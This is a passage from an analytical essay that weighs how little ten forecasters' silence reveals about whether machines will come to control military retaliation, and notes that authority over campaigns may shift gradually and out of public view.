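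The ten forecasters' silence about machine command is only weak evidence that they consider it unlikely. Suppose that forecasters who expected machines to control retaliation would mention it 10 percent of the time, and those who didn't would mention it 5 percent of the time. The chance that none of the ten would mention it is then 35 percent if they all expect it and 60 percent if none do. Their silence should therefore make us only slightly more confident that machine retaliation is unlikely. Even this assumes that they formed their views independently, but six of the ten forecasts come from Ukrainians involved in the same war.

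Most of these people also had good reasons not to discuss operational and strategic decisions. Journalists ask drone makers and drone commanders about drones, and the officers who plan nuclear retaliation rarely discuss it in public. Authority over campaigns is also hard to forecast because it may shift through many small changes in how a staff works, with no single event that a forecaster could date. If Zaluzhnyi turns out to be right in 2027, we will have learned a lot about who picks individual targets such as trucks, but very little about who decides whether a campaign should attack airfields or bridges.
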